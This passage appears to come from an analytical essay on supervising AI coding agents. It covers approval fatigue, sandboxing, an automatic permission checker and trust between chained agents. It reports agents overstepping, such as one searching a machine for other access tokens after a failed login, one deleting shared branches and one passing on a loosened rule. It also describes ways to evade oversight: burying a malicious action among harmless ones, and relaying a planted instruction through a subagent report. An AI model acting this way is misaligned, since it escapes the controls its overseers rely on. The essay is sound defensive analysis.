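where $q$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $c$ is the chance that the reviewer notices, and $H$ is the damage if nobody stops it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones. If a bad command could do \$50,000 of damage to the developer's machine and the shop's accounts, each prompt prevents \$25 of damage on average, which is well worth a few seconds of reading. If the command runs in a sandbox and can only spoil \$50 worth of work, the prompt prevents 2.5 cents of damage. The numbers are invented, but they show how limiting the damage can make a prompt not worth answering.

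After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. Users also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

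Anthropic thinks experienced users interrupt agents more because they have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, though they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interrupting works best inside a sandbox, where a user who notices a mistake a minute late usually loses a minute's work. It can't undo an action that reaches outside the sandbox, such as emailing a customer.

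### What does a 93% approval rate show?

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and interpreted this as a sign of fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure proves that people had stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful.

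The approval rate depends on three things:

$A = (1-h)(1-r) + hm$

Here $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the share of harmless requests that users reject, and $m$ is the share of harmful requests that they approve. If $h = 0.001$, users would have a 93% approval rate if they caught every harmful request and rejected 6.9% of the harmless ones, or if they caught no harmful requests and rejected 7.0% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating $m$, the number that matters.

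Medicine has a similar problem. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of software that warns doctors about drug allergies, reports that doctors override more than 90% of the warnings, partly because the warnings aren't specific enough. A doctor may override a warning after reading it carefully and judging it useless.

Anthropic has since tried to measure $m$ directly. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, the prompt worth \$25 in the example above would be worth about \$7.

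This is much better evidence of poor reviewing than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic checker.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits other research on repeated warnings. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites an experiment in which people's attention to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports a brain-scan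 study of how responses to security warnings weaken with repetition.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish growing numb to a repeated alert from having too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones. Fewer prompts should help with both, but a prompt nobody understands will be hard to judge even if it is the only one that day.

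Many approval prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

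People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. They were most likely to let the assistant phone the airport (88%) and least likely to let it announce publicly that they were travelling (21%).

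Yan's results are also a reason not to expect too much from fewer prompts. One group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, with "allow", "ask" and "never" as the options. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group then approved 67% of the overreaching actions it was asked about. Yan doesn't establish why, but writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

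Developers who are careful about code aren't necessarily careful about approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70% compared with 43%). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver work, so a company shouldn't treat them as evidence that its staff trust the agent.

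If reviewers do tire, asking them about everything could be less safe than asking them less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it shows what could happen rather than how real reviewers behave.

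Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the reviewer had to check 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the reviewer had to check only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A misaligned agent could use the same tactic without having to persuade the reviewer of anything. This is a good argument for sandboxing routine work, because the reviewer then sees fewer prompts and a bad request is harder to hide.

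### A checker that can't hear the agent's excuses

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that decides whether to allow each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results its tools return. The engineers removed the prose so the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. The monitors that Mythos 5's reasoning misled lacked this protection.

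The checker's fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A second stage rechecks the blocked actions, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raises the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the project's history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

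If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the checker would stop 83 of the 100 overreaching actions in every 100,000. It would also block about 400 harmless ones, nearly five for each overreaching action it stops. These mistaken blocks are tolerable because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the checker returns the decision to the user.

Its performance varies a great deal with the test.

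| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 81% | 32% of those the checker examined |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not tested |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. The paper attributes the gap between its result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The figure is high partly because the checker never examines edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions that changed anything. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. The checker also missed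 70% of the harmful actions it did examine. Anthropic has improved the checker since April, so the current figure may be lower.

The checker did far better than the paid testers on the commands the testers saw. It blocked 800 that they approved, while they refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The checker also didn't get worse as sessions went on.

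In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than constant prompts but points to the 11% it missed. He describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download another package before running the tests. The download looks like ordinary preparation, and he doubts that any checker could recognise the attack. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and describes the checker as one layer of protection to use inside a sandbox.

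### Would deleting the sandbox undo it?

One way to decide whether a sandbox justifies skipping approval for an action is to consider what effects would remain if the sandbox and everything in it were deleted immediately afterwards. If the only effect would be some lost work, the sandbox limits the harm, and the agent can reasonably act without asking. Something else has to limit any other effect that would remain.

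Messages to people fail this test because the reader remembers them. Code that others will run fails the test once it leaves the sandbox. Actions through a connected account fail because they change records on somebody else's computer, as when the agent in CoSAI's example cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. A request for wider access also fails because granting it would change the boundary, and a boundary can't justify less caution in deciding where to set it.

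This limit holds even if people miss most of the dangerous commands they review. Missing them would justify relying less on human approval, but it wouldn't make actions outside the sandbox any safer. Those actions would then need a firmer restriction, such as an account that can't make payments.

The agent that fixes the checkout page does several things that need different treatment.

| Action | What limits the harm? | What the agent may do |
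|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The sandbox | Run them freely |
| Deleting files | The sandbox, if the files are copies | Delete copies freely and ask about anything else |
| Installing a package | The sandbox at first, then a person | Install it for testing, but ask before adding it to the shop |
| Writing the explanation | Neither | Write it, but the developer shouldn't rely on it |
| Merging the change | A person | Propose the merge only |
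| Asking for a password | A person | Ask, through a fixed form |

The agent should be able to run tests without asking for approval, since it may need to run them dozens of times. The exception is a test that contacts a live service, because deleting the container won't reverse what the test did outside it, such as charging a customer's card during a checkout test.

An agent can delete files as safely as it can run tests if its container holds only a copy of the project. Deleting files isn't safe if the developer has shared the original folder, especially if it contains work that nobody has saved elsewhere. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted a project's branches from a shared server, though the command may have run on the engineer's own machine.

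While the agent tests a package, the sandbox limits what a harmful one can reach, although data can still leak through approved addresses. The larger risk comes if the agent adds the package to the shop's list of dependencies, because it will then run on the shop's servers and on other developers' computers. By default, Anthropic's checker makes an exception for packages that the project already lists. This is sensible because somebody presumably chose those packages, but a listed package can still become malicious.

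The agent's explanation is the hardest case, because it bypasses the sandbox and only the developer, whom it might mislead, could check it. The developer can still decide whether to merge by looking at the changed code and at tests the agent couldn't edit, using the explanation as a guide to where to look.

Merging needs a person because merged code gains the shop's access to customers' orders. The agent can still do everything before the merge. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy enforces a branch restriction like the one on GitHub's agent, so Claude can save its work as often as needed without changing the code that customers use.

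An agent that asks for a password is often making an honest request. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access about 12% of the time. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent whose login had failed began searching the computer for other access tokens, which is much worse than asking. A company should therefore let agents ask, and focus on how to respond. The person can often withhold the password and still get the job done by having a proxy use it for one narrow purpose. If they do hand it over, deleting the sandbox later won't undo anything the agent has done with it.

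### When the gatekeeper is another agent

Larger jobs often involve a chain of agents. Suppose an orchestrating agent is asked to fix the checkout page and gives the work to a subagent, which runs in a tight sandbox and reports that the page is fixed and all the tests pass. The orchestrator, which can merge code and write to the developer, is now a gatekeeper. It receives the subagent's report much as the developer received the explanation in the simpler case.

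The sandbox limits what the subagent's code can do, but the subagent's report leaves the sandbox, and the orchestrator may act on it with far more access. If the subagent reads a web page with a planted instruction, it could repeat that instruction in the report. Anthropic warns that an orchestrator may trust a subagent's output more than a raw tool result because the output seems to come from its own system.

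Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything the orchestrator asks for looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic's checker therefore examines a task before the orchestrator hands it over, while the task can still be compared with what the user said. When the work comes back, the checker examines the subagent's whole record of actions. If it finds a problem then, it adds a warning to the subagent's report but still delivers the report, so the orchestrator has to decide how seriously to take the warning.

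Both kinds of misplaced trust appeared in OpenAI's incidents. An agent attacking Hugging Face accepted another agent's go-ahead as authorisation, and in one of the monitoring cases an agent passed a loosened version of a rule to its helper. If a restriction had a 95% chance of surviving each handover between agents intact, and the handovers were independent, it would have only a 77% chance of surviving five. Passing on the user's exact words would avoid much of this loss.

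CoSAI recommends that a subagent's authority be no broader than that of the orchestrator it works for, and that a system refuse the task if it can't enforce this. The orchestrator should also treat the subagent's report as it would treat text from any outside source. The subagent could return a few fixed fields, such as the names of the files it changed, and a program outside its control could run the tests again. The subagent could then still waste time with a false report, but it couldn't get a broken change merged by claiming that the tests had passed.

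Models have some advantages as gatekeepers. They don't tire, and a company can hide the other agent's arguments from them, which would be difficult with a human colleague. But if a company uses the same model for every gatekeeper, they will all share its weaknesses, so a request that fools one may fool them all. The developer still has a reason to look at the code before merging it, even if every agent in the chain has approved it.

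### What strict limits cost

The main objection to this is that the most useful work lies outside the sandbox. An agent that can't send messages, use accounts or change live systems leaves people to finish every job by hand. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and tasks that need the network or the host break the isolation. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval for every action, because it expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

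The gains from more freedom may be large. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests. The second figure is weaker evidence, because the people who choose auto mode may already have been the most productive, and because somebody has to review the extra pull requests.

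Strict limits can also protect people less than looser ones, because people may switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and Anthropic says that permission prompts were pushing engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, towards that mode. Babcock and colleagues had predicted that researchers would switch off containment they found inconvenient.

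These are strong arguments against asking a person to approve every action, but weaker ones against asking about the few actions whose effects last. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person who approved only those would see about 8 requests in every 1,000 actions. Claude made these estimates from limited information, and an action that could be reversed in principle may still do harm before anyone notices. Even so, approving only the irreversible actions would probably be a modest burden for most current work.

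Developers can also limit what an agent does outside the sandbox in ways other than requiring approval. They can give it read-only access to the order database, a spending cap, or permission to write emails that are sent an hour later unless somebody cancels them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Measures like these extend some of the sandbox's advantages to actions outside it.

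The objection is strongest for agents whose only job is dealing with people. An assistant that answers a shop's customers sends hundreds of irreversible messages a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. The shop might reasonably let it answer questions about delivery times by itself and require approval for refunds above \$50. To justify that, the shop would need to know how often the replies are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does, neither of which depends on the quality of the sandbox around the assistant's code.
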